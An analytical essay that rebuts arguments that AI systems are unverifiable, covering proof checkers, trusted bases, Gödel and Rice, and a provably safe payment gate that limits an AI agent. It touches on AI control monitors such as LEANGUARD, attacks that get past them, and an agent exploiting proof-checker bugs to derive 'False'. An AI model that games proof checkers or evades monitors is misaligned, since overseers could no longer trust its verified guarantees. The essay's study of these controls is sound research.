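# Unverifiability of AI Systems and the Infinite Regress of Verifiers

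## What a safety proof is and what has to be trusted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a stated requirement. A test checks the program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. Engineers have used formal verification on a C compiler, cryptographic code and operating system kernels. Such proofs would be valuable for AI systems because nobody can list in advance all the inputs these systems will receive.

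Most safety proofs are too long and tedious for people to check, so computers check them. Anyone who relies on such a proof also relies on the checking program, and may reasonably ask who checked that program. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) concluded from this question that nobody can verify an AI system with complete certainty. He counted Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what formal theories can prove, among the further obstacles. Judging either claim requires knowing what a proof is and what its reader takes on trust.

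### Theories, proofs and checkers

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. An axiom is a statement that the theory takes as a starting point. A rule of inference permits a step from earlier statements to a new one. For example, from "A" and "if A then B", one may infer "B". A proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the condition that an algorithm must be able to recognise the axioms and the correct applications of the rules. An algorithm can therefore also decide whether any given list of statements is a proof.

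The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms fix how addition and multiplication work. The rest are instances of induction, one for each property $\varphi$ that the language can express:

$$\varphi(0) \wedge \forall n\,[\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n+1)] \rightarrow \forall n\,\varphi(n)$$

In words: if 0 has the property, and the property always carries over from one number to the next, then every number has it.

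A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a safety proof in such a theory would be worthless, because the theory would also prove the program dangerous.

The theorem in a safety proof contains a specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. People usually write these proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) used Lean to verify part of a system that certifies computations on a blockchain. Their paper, *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, explains that most of a proof assistant's software helps the user find a proof. A small, carefully written part called the kernel checks each step against the axioms and rules, then accepts or rejects the whole proof. If a bug elsewhere in the software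 produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Nobody has to trust a language model that writes proofs either, because the kernel checks those proofs in the same way.

Avigad and colleagues use "trusted computing base" as another name for the kernel. Other engineers use the term more broadly, as in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), where it includes everything outside the verification that the system's correct operation depends on. The broader sense is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a proof, so here the trusted base means everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to have its intended meaning.

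### Deciding, finding and checking

People use "verify" for three tasks of very different difficulty: deciding for every program whether it is safe, finding a proof that one program is safe, and checking an existing proof.

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a gatekeeper who reads programs and must predict whether each will ever perform a forbidden action, "opening the safe". For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and opens the safe only if it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a gatekeeper who was right about every program could tell whether any computation ever stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this, since one could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and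 then does the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

The obstacle can occur in very short programs. Pérez-Acle's example checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Running it for a million steps cannot prove that it is safe, though if it is unsafe, a long enough run would show that.

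All of this concerns a method that must work for *every* program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves a similar result about whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given standard of conduct. It emphasizes "arbitrary" because the theorem does not rule out systems that people build with guarantees from the start. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are mostly ones that somebody constructed to be hard. But random programs are a poor stand-in for deployed software, so the logical point matters more than the simulations.

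Trying to prove one particular program safe has better prospects, but it may fail. The program may be unsafe, a proof may exist that nobody finds, or the program may be safe but have no proof under the available rules. Pérez-Acle constructs an example of the last case for any set of certification rules that never certifies an unsafe program. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the program would be unsafe. The rules never certify an unsafe program, so no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without opening the safe.

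Proof attempts also fail in more ordinary ways. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), an AI prover proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements about translated solutions to programming-contest problems. In *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build whole verified code repositories, some agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out. A statement left unproved after such a run may be false, or true but hard to prove.

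Checking a finished proof avoids these problems. The checker goes through the lines in order and tests whether each is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. There are finitely many lines and each test ends, so the checker always reaches a verdict. A proof can be very long (Yampolskiy mentions a computer proof that takes up 200 terabytes), but checking it is entirely mechanical. It remains possible even though no algorithm can decide safety for all programs. Someone who has received a proof needs only to have it checked and to understand what it proves.

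### A payment gate

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy things on its behalf. The agent cannot pay anyone directly. It sends payment requests, each for a whole number of dollars, to a small ordinary program called the gate. The gate keeps a running total of the payments it has approved, and it approves a request only if the new total would be at most $200.

Write $T_n$ for the total after $n$ requests and $r_n$ for the amount of the $n$-th request. The total starts at $T_0 = 0$, and the gate follows this rule:

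$$T_{n+1} = \begin{cases} T_n + r_{n+1} & \text{if } T_n + r_{n+1} \le 200 \\ T_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent requests 120, then 90, then 80, then 1, the gate approves the 120, refuses the 90 (which would make 210), approves the 80 and refuses the 1. The total is then 200 and will stay there.

The specification is that the total never exceeds 200. The corresponding theorem is that $T_n \le 200$ for every $n$ and every sequence of requests $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences. The proof is by induction on the number of requests.

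- Before any request, the total is 0, and 0 is at most 200.
- Assume that the total after $n$ requests is at most 200, and let another request arrive. If the gate approves it, then $T_n + r_{n+1} \le 200$, because that is the condition for approval, and this sum is the new total. If the gate refuses it, the new total equals the old one, which is at most 200 by assumption.

By the induction axiom, the total is at most 200 after any number of requests. Peano arithmetic is more than strong enough for this argument, which takes a few lines in a proof assistant.

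The proof does not mention the agent. The theorem holds for all sequences of requests, and any agent, whatever its internal workings, can only produce some sequence of requests. The same limit therefore applies to a helpful agent, a broken one, and one that has studied the gate's source code to find a way around it. The impossibility result about deciding the behaviour of arbitrary programs does not rule out this proof, because the proof concerns only the gate, a program of a few lines that was written with the proof in mind.

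*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) has a general theorem of this sort. If a deterministic checker outside the language model decides on every action, and the checker is correctly implemented, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the checker denies. This conclusion nearly restates the theorem's assumptions. The payment gate's theorem is a little more informative because it derives a limit on the accumulated total from a rule about single requests.

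The proof ignores the agent's mind and so gives no assurance about it. The agent may spend the 200 dollars on rubbish, send the money to a fraudster, or talk an employee into paying from another account.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate like this, a monitor written in Lean that sits between language-model agents and the tools they use to issue refunds or change flights. The monitor compares every proposed action with a fixed policy, and a machine-checked proof shows that its decisions match a separate mathematical definition of what the policy permits. One example in the paper is a spending budget much like the one above. If 60 of 100 units are already spent, a request for 70 exceeds the limit, and a search can propose 40 instead.

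In simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids, and guarded agents carried out none. The theorem implies this result for guarded agents if its assumptions hold, so the experiment is better read as a test of those assumptions, which are that every consequential action passes through the monitor and that the monitor has accurate information about the accounts. The guarantee does not apply to attacks in which the harm is in the text of the agent's reply. Sankar and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it.

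### The layers that remain

Suppose the company receives the gate's source code, the proof, and a message from a proof assistant that its kernel has accepted the proof. To rely on the 200-dollar limit, the company still has to trust four things.

1. The theory. Its axioms and rules must at least be consistent.
2. The kernel. It must accept only genuine proofs in that theory. A soundness bug, an error that makes a checker accept a proof of something false, would defeat it.
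3. The compiler and the machine. The theorem is about the gate as a mathematical object, while the company runs a compiled version of the gate on a physical computer. The kernel, too, runs on some computer.
4. The match between the theorem and the real payment system. Every payment has to go through the gate, the total has to survive a restart, the program's integers must not overflow, and 200 has to be the limit that the company actually wanted.

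*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates two questions that a reader should ask. A machine can answer the formal question of whether the file contains a derivation in the stated theory. Only a person can answer the informal question of whether the derived formula means what people claim it means, because that requires comparing the formula with an idea in somebody's head. The reader can skip the body of the proof but has to read the theorem, its assumptions and every definition it depends on, because a kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. For the same reason, *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, counts the theorem statement as part of the trusted base.

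A compiler may have to be trusted because it translated the program being verified or because it built the kernel that checks the proof. *Trust*, a page of Lean's documentation, explains that a proof about a program needs only a working kernel and a computer to run it on, but confidence that the *compiled* program behaves as the proof describes also requires trust in the compiler that translated it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) responds to OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. It objects that a reader of those proofs must trust the kernel, the C++ compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath.

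Larger projects publish similar but longer lists of assumptions. seL4 is a verified operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Its developers' page *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the consistency of higher-order logic, and the correctness of the prover on this particular proof. The developers consider the last two unlikely to fail and advise worried readers to focus on the hardware and low-level code. They have an interest in saying so, but they also argue that checking a proof is an easy problem for a computer.

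Some of the things that have to be trusted would hardly occur to an outsider. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. The proof's trusted base includes a formal model of the processor, the tool that translates this model into Rocq, Rocq's own kernel, and a Python script that converts the compiled operating system into a file that Rocq can read. If the script garbled a few bytes, the theorem would be about a different program from the one that runs on the processor.

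How much checking a proof needs depends partly on where it comes from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs in the checker or disguise the statement. It puts AI-generated proofs that no person has reviewed in the malicious class. For this class, it recommends checking the proof with several separately written kernels against a copy of the theorem statement from a trusted source. According to the same page, this still assumes, among other things, that Lean's logic is sound and that no single bug affects all the kernels.

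As Yampolskiy states it, the regress of verifiers begins with the kernel, the program that checks a proof. A proof deserves no more trust than the kernel that checked it, and the kernel needs its own checker, which needs another, and so on without end.

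## Judging the regress argument

Yampolskiy gets from proofs in general to AI in five steps:

1. A proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that checked it.
2. Every verifier needs verifying too, and so does whatever verifies it, without end.
3. Nobody can therefore be certain that a proof is correct. More checking only makes it more probable.
4. An AI system can serve as a verifier.
5. AI is therefore unverifiable, and so potentially unsafe.

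He uses "verifier" to mean anything that checks a proof step by step: a mathematician, the mathematical community, a program, or some future superintelligence. He adds that the chain of verifiers usually ends with a single human, whose inner workings nobody can currently verify.

He also concedes that probabilistic verification should be able to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". In his acknowledgements, he applies the argument to itself and calls it "not guaranteed to be correct, but probably" correct. Someone deciding whether to rely on a proof could accept both statements, but the word "unverifiable" is a problem.

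### Earlier versions of the argument

Most of the people Yampolskiy cites drew weaker conclusions than he does. His account of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem comes partly from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which argues that a proof becomes credible as people discuss it, referee it, restate it in their own terms and use it in other work. The same process exposes errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues expected program verification to fail because proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them.

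"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that the verifier made no mistake, but objects that the programmer still would not know how reliable the program was or what it would do outside its limits. This objection differs from the regress argument, which questions whether the verifier itself is correct.

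The regress itself came up six months later in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of readers' letters with a reply. Harvey Abramson imagined a verifier for programs in the language Euclid that was itself written in Euclid. He asked why anyone would believe it if it checked its own code and reported "Verified", and what would check a higher-level verifier if one were needed. De Millo and colleagues were among the harshest critics of verification, but even they did not adopt this argument. They replied that Abramson was technically correct, but that his point "does not necessarily imply that verification is meaningless".

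Other letters attacked the original paper. W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces either. He estimated that a computer of the time could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of mathematics from logic, in under two hours. He also objected to the inference from "we cannot prove every correct program correct" to "it is futile to try to prove any program correct", which reappears in the AI literature.

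De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that proofs improved software more than testing did, which was a fair challenge in 1979. They also predicted that the message on a real system would never read "VERIFIED", but they were wrong, as seL4 and the verified C compiler show. De Millo and Lipton still hold their position. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) reports on an online debate about the paper at which both speakers and the moderator agreed with it.

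The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a similar view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and thinks a certificate is a poor substitute for a mathematician's own scrutiny. This seems right about mathematical understanding, but the company with the payment gate only needs to know whether the 200-dollar limit holds, and it can learn that from a proof that gives nobody any insight.

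The philosopher James Fetzer came closer to the regress in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he sees no special difficulty in proofs about abstract, mathematical machines, but says that for claims about physical machines, the question "How do we verify the verifiers?" leads to a regress. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other verification researchers objected that this was a straw man, because nobody in the field had promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had. He also denied having called verification useless. He had argued that it cannot guarantee how a program will perform, and that nobody should pursue it believing that it can.

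By then the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. In a later online message, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, rejected Fetzer's conclusions but also called program verification a branch of applied mathematics. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, recalled the thesis as "program verification is impossible" and refuted it in a few lines by pointing out that a one-step proof shows that any program meets a specification logically equivalent to "true". This refutes the thesis as Ladkin worded it, but it is less clear that Fetzer held that version.

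Yampolskiy also quotes Cristian Calude and co-authors, who observe that one eventually runs out of people and machines to check a proof, and that all of them could have made a mistake. They are right, but this shows only that checkers are fallible. Calude and Christine Müller later claimed that "one cannot prove the correctness of the formal prover itself", which is too strong. Researchers have since written machine-checked correctness proofs for proof checkers, although those proofs have assumptions of their own. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Yampolskiy also cites, asks who will guard the guards but does not answer in the quoted passage.

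### Regress, circle or assumption

Philosophers call the general problem Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient Greek sceptic. If someone gives a reason for a belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on, the reasons either never end, go round in a circle, or stop at something for which the person gives no further reason.

Yampolskiy's classification of verifiers has an entry for each outcome. A meta-verifier checks other verifiers, which leads to the regress. A self-verifier checks itself, which is the circle. People accept the verdicts of an "axiomatically correct" verifier without justification, as they accept an axiom. He rightly rejects the self-verifier as a way out because a faulty one might report that it is correct. For example, a checker that accepts everything will also accept a proof of its own correctness.

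The trilemma applies to every belief anyone holds, including the belief that a bridge will hold a lorry. So it cannot show that software or AI is less verifiable than anything else people rely on.

The regress argument also relies on an ambiguity in "every verifier needs verifying". This could mean that a verifier has to *be* correct, since otherwise its verdict is worthless. That is true, but it doesn't start a regress, because a kernel can be correct without anyone having proved it so. It could also mean that somebody has to *prove* a verifier correct before anyone may rely on it. This does start a regress, but Yampolskiy gives no argument for such a strict requirement, and no field of knowledge could meet it. A chemist, for example, trusts a thermometer after testing it in melting ice and boiling water, without proving it correct.

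Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 what happens when someone imposes the strict requirement on logic itself. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet see why it must accept Z. Achilles therefore asks it to grant a further premise (C) that if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Now it needs a premise (D) that if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true. The list of premises grows forever, and the Tortoise never accepts Z.

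The usual diagnosis is that Achilles went wrong by agreeing to write C down as another premise. A rule of inference is something a reasoner *uses*, and no collection of written premises can replace using it. Likewise, a proof that a kernel applies the rules correctly is another text, and a reader or program must apply rules to it to reach its conclusion. Such a proof can be excellent evidence, but anyone who accepts it still relies on something that carries out inferences.

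So the chain of checkers has to stop at something unproved, which here is the correctness of the kernel. The safety proof assumes that the kernel is correct, but there can still be plenty of other evidence for it. The induction for the payment gate is short enough to check by hand. Experts can read the kernel's source code, its users have run it on a great many other proofs, and a separately written program can check the same file. Any of these might expose a faulty kernel, but none of them proves that the kernel is correct.

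Yampolskiy's "axiomatically correct" verifier is unlike this, because it need not disclose how it reaches its verdicts. The label would fit a vendor's system if the vendor said only that the system had approved a program and refused to release the proof. A buyer would then be relying on the vendor's authority alone, and should ask for the proof.

The human at the end of the chain is less of a problem than Yampolskiy suggests. One can measure a proofreader's reliability without knowing how their brain works, for example by planting errors in a text and counting how many they find.

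A kernel does the same simple job on a ten-line proof as on one that fills 200 terabytes. Hardly anyone could check an AI-written program by eye, but an expert can read the kernel that checks the program's proof. The regress would still be worrying if each checker were as complicated as the thing it checked, since the last one would then be no easier to examine than the first.

In 1989, McCarthy made the related point that a great deal of human work on checking the verifier may be worthwhile if many people will use it, since it is a single program. He also recommended using the verifier on a proof of its own specification. He admitted that the result would not be conclusive, but thought a bug was unlikely to take just the form needed to make the verifier overstate its own reliability. This reasoning is plausible for accidental bugs but less reassuring when whoever supplied the proof may have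 searched for a bug to exploit.

### From "not certain" to "unverifiable"

The first three steps support the conclusion that nobody can be absolutely certain a system is safe. People who build verified software accept this. McCarthy listed five ways a verified program can still go wrong, and seL4's developers publish their assumptions.

In Yampolskiy's paper, "unverifiable" means only that no check is 100% accurate. Pythagoras's theorem and the program in a pocket calculator are also unverifiable in that sense. The word is therefore useless for deciding what to rely on, because it applies equally to a proof that several independent proof-checking kernels have accepted and to one that nobody has checked. "AI is unverifiable" sounds like a finding specific to AI because readers naturally take it to mean that checking AI is impossible or pointless.

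The step from verifiers to AI adds nothing to the argument. Yampolskiy writes that AI cannot be verified because AI can serve as a verifier, and verifiers cannot be verified. The conclusion that certainty is unavailable already followed for all software, whether or not any of it can check proofs. The stronger conclusion, that nobody can usefully prove anything about an AI system, does not follow. The fact that *some* AI systems could work as verifiers does not determine what can be proved about a particular system with a particular specification. Even if the agent in the payment example can check proofs, the gate will still stop it from spending more than 200 dollars.

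Yampolskiy himself later supplied a counterexample in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is an AI that people can verify from its source code, and calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". But verifying that program also requires a verifier, which is as open to the regress as any other, so if the regress prevents verification, the tic-tac-toe program is unverifiable too.

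His main concern in the later paper is the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and his reasons for this concern don't depend on the regress. Such a system would learn new behaviour and act in situations its designers never considered, so they could not predict what it would do. This is a serious problem for any general specification of good behaviour, but less serious for a limit like the gate's, which holds however unpredictable the agent is.

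He also holds that anything short of 100% safety is insufficient when human extinction is at stake. No safety measure meets that standard, so the standard cannot help anyone choose between measures. It might support not building such systems at all, but that argument would be about how much risk is acceptable and would need an estimate of the risk.

### Does a general AI need a general AI to supervise it?

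Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a more technical version of the argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He considers plans in which AI systems supervise other AI systems, and describes a tower in which $M_1$ has to certify that a general AI, $M_0$, is safe, $M_2$ has to certify $M_1$, and so on. In his view, any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI. Every level would then have the same problem as the bottom one, and the top level would have no supervisor.

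The argument depends on the premise that only a general AI can audit a general AI. If a small, fixed program could audit one, the tower could end at $M_1$ with a program that people can examine. Gumbau Mezquita defends the premise with a dilemma. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits can check only part of that system's behaviour, and the system may misbehave in the rest. To check all of it, the supervisor has to be Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. He says that being Turing-complete makes the supervisor an AGI.

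To show that weak supervisors fail, he considers one whose verdict depends only on the system's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs. If the system is changed so that it misbehaves only on an input $w^*$ outside that set, the supervisor's verdict stays the same. The proof is correct, but the supervisor in it is a tester. A proof checker checks a proof about the program instead of sampling its behaviour. The payment gate's theorem covers every sequence of requests, so no $w^*$ can fall outside it.

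The other half of the dilemma has problems too. Almost every general-purpose programming language is Turing-complete, and an interpreter for a simple one can be very short, so being able to run any program falls far short of general intelligence. The theorem about the tower also assumes that every supervisor rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita says that supervisors must do so to audit a general AI, but the reasoning he cites concerns only Turing-completeness. A kernel, for example, does not change between one proof and the next unless somebody installs a new version.

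Even with these assumptions, the mathematics establishes only that no algorithm can tell, for *every* possible system, whether the next self-modification will preserve its safety status. He concludes from this that nobody can certify in advance that the particular supervisor $M_1$ will keep working properly. Maurer criticised this inference in 1979. The conclusion does not follow, because designers can choose one supervisor, restrict the ways in which it may change, and try to prove that those changes are harmless.

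Gumbau Mezquita grants much of this elsewhere in the paper. He accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, at least in principle. He also discusses a scheme in which the AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts, and says that the verifier "remains fast and tractable". Under this scheme, the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the verifier. An AI that modifies itself would also have to wait for a new check after each change, which he counts as a loss of availability and speed. But someone who already has a proof has what the scheme requires.

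His argument does apply to supervisors that judge another AI by watching a sample of its behavior. Such supervisors can miss anything outside the sample, and adding more of them does not guarantee that their verdicts are correct. His appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which Yampolskiy also makes, is a separate argument.

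## Judging the claims drawn from Gödel's theorems

Gödel's theorems do not imply that nobody can prove an AI system is safe. The argument that they do rests on two premises, that any formal theory strong enough to describe an AI system leaves some truths unproved and that it cannot prove its own consistency. Both premises are correct under fairly mild conditions. The main flaw in the argument is that the theorems guarantee only that some statements lack proofs, and do not settle whether a particular safety statement is one of them.

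### The two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem applies to every formal theory that is consistent, has axioms that an algorithm can recognise, and contains a little arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly Peano arithmetic without induction, is enough. Every such theory is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a statement the theory can neither prove nor refute. The arithmetic condition excludes some useful theories. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory of natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it.

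The proof begins by coding statements and proofs as numbers, much as a computer stores text. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic has a formula $\mathrm{Prf}_F(p,s)$ meaning "$p$ codes a proof in $F$ of the statement with code $s$", and $F$ can verify or refute each particular instance of it. Gödel then constructed a sentence $G$ for which $F$ proves

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg\exists p\,\mathrm{Prf}_F(p,\ulcorner G\urcorner)$$

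where $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ is the code of $G$. In other words, $G$ is true exactly when $F$ has no proof of it.

Suppose $F$ proved $G$. That proof would have some code $p$, and $F$ could prove that $p$ codes a proof of $G$, so $F$ would also prove $\neg G$. A consistent theory cannot prove both, so $F$ does not prove $G$, which makes $G$ true. Now suppose $F$ proved $\neg G$. It would then prove that some number codes a proof of $G$, while refuting this for 0, 1, 2 and every other number. Gödel ruled out this case by assuming slightly more than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence for which consistency is enough.

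Pérez-Acle's program applies Gödel's construction to software. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one, so the statement "This program is safe" is true exactly when the rules do not certify it.

The second incompleteness theorem concerns the statement that $F$ is consistent:

$$\mathrm{Con}(F) := \forall p\,\neg\mathrm{Prf}_F(p,\ulcorner 0=1\urcorner)$$

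If $F$ is consistent, it does not prove $\mathrm{Con}(F)$. The usual proof requires $F$ to contain a bit more than Robinson arithmetic. Primitive recursive arithmetic, which permits induction only for properties that a mechanical test can check, is enough. The argument above that a consistent $F$ does not prove $G$ is simple enough to formalize in $F$, so $F$ proves $\mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G$. If $F$ also proved $\mathrm{Con}(F)$, it would prove $G$, which is impossible if $F$ is consistent.

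Both theorems are about what one particular theory can prove. Another theory may prove a statement that the first cannot. Set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### Safety statements

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, give the general form of a safety statement. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, after running on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has broken the specification. Anyone can test this for particular values by running the program that long. Safety is then

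$$\mathrm{Safe}(P) := \forall x\,\forall s\,\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

Logicians call this a Π1 statement, meaning a claim that every number passes some mechanical test. (Inputs and lists of requests count because they can be coded as numbers.) The negation of a Π1 statement is a Σ1 statement, a claim that some number passes a mechanical test. One example, such as an attacker's exploit, is enough to establish it.

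Some requirements have a different form. "The gate eventually answers every request" means that for every request there is *some* step at which the gate answers it. No finite run can refute this, since the gate might still answer later.

Gödel's sentence $G$ is also a Π1 statement, because it is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of $G$. So the theorems apply to the class of statements that safety proofs are about, and every suitable theory leaves some true Π1 statement unproved. But this class also includes the statement that $a+b=b+a$ for all $a$ and $b$, which Peano arithmetic proves in a few lines.

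The payment gate's limit is also easy to prove. The proof uses induction only for the property "the total after $n$ requests is at most 200", which an algorithm can check for any given $n$, so even primitive recursive arithmetic proves the limit. Kang and Kim call such a property an invariant. It holds at the start, every step of the program preserves it, and it rules out a violation. The gate's induction step involves only addition and comparison, so an algorithm can settle it.

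### A correct checker and a consistent theory

Write $T$ for the theory in which someone has proved a system safe, and $C$ for the checker. People who ask whether the checker is "sound" may have either of two statements in mind. One is that $C$ implements $T$ correctly:

$$\forall p\,\forall\sigma\,[\,C \text{ accepts } p \text{ as a proof of } \sigma \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Prf}_T(p,\ulcorner\sigma\urcorner)\,]$$

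The other is $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, that $T$ proves no contradiction.

A checker correctly implements a theory $T$ if it matches the definition of a proof in $T$. A typical correctness proof shows from the checker's code that it passes a line only if the line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, then concludes by induction that every file it accepts is a proof in $T$. This argument doesn't depend on whether the axioms are true, so a program can correctly implement even an inconsistent theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, primitive recursive arithmetic is enough to develop the theory of formulas and proofs, so $T$ can usually prove that a well-written checker implements $T$. Gödel's second theorem does not rule this out, and researchers have produced such proofs for real checkers.

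The confusion arises when someone defines a correct checker as one that never accepts a falsehood. If a checker accepts all and only the proofs in $T$, the claim that it never accepts a proof of $0=1$ is just $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, which a consistent $T$ cannot prove.

A buyer who holds an accepted safety proof needs both facts, at different points in the reasoning:

1. The checker accepted the file as a proof of $\mathrm{Safe}(P)$.
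2. The checker implements $T$ correctly, so $T$ proves $\mathrm{Safe}(P)$.
3. $T$ is consistent, so $\mathrm{Safe}(P)$ is true.

Consistency is enough for the last step. A consistent theory can prove false statements, but not false Π1 statements if it contains Robinson arithmetic. Kang and Kim give the standard argument, which runs as follows for the gate. Suppose $T$ proves that the 200-dollar limit always holds, but it does not. Then some list of requests takes the total above 200 dollars. Computing that total takes finitely many steps, which $T$ can reproduce, so $T$ also proves that the limit fails and is therefore inconsistent.

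A consistent theory can still prove a false claim that something *will* happen. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The enlarged theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually find one and stop, but the program never will. Someone relying on a proof that a system always responds must therefore assume more about the theory behind the proof than someone relying on a proof that the system never exceeds a spending limit.

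Gödel's second theorem does have a consequence for safety proofs, because the buyer has to assume that $T$ is consistent, which $T$ cannot prove. A proof of $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ inside $T$ would have been poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The more serious loss is that no *weaker* theory can prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ either, because $T$ could then prove it too. A stronger theory can, but anyone who doubted $T$ has even more reason to doubt the stronger theory.

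The assumption that $T$ is consistent is at least familiar. Kang and Kim observe that the safety of each new program is a new statement, whereas the consistency of $T$ is a single statement that all proofs in $T$ share and that logicians have had a long time to examine. The assumption can also be very weak. Lean's logic is far stronger than the gate requires, and a contradiction in it would not invalidate the proof in primitive recursive arithmetic.

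So far, implementation failures have been the more practical concern. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in its kernel, one of which an OpenAI agent had exploited to derive "False" in two ways. These bugs were faults in the program, not in the theory it implements, and Kang and Kim cite them as cases in which the program accepted something that was not a proof in that theory.

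### Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot

Gumbau Mezquita makes the most elaborate of the recent impossibility arguments, combining three classical theorems.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof is the same as for the gatekeeper, except that instead of opening the safe when the computation finishes, the program starts to behave like one known to have the property. (If a program that never answers already has the property, the proof uses a program that lacks it.) Kang and Kim note that Rice's theorem does not strictly cover escaping from a sandbox, because an escape is an event during a run. They prove the corresponding result directly, assuming that an unsafe program exists and that a harmless computation can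 run before it.

Rice's theorem establishes that every algorithm for deciding safety fails on some program. Ruling out the verification of a particular system would require a single program on which every algorithm fails. No such program exists, because for any given program, either the algorithm that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is right. A proof is still needed to know which answer is right, but Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof for a particular program.

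Gumbau Mezquita correctly concludes from Gödel's theorems that a verifier working in a theory with enough arithmetic must be incomplete or inconsistent. (He also wrongly claims that first-order logic is too weak for Peano arithmetic, which is itself a first-order theory, but his conclusion does not depend on this.) An incomplete verifier fails to certify some safe systems, but that is no reason to doubt the certificates it does issue.

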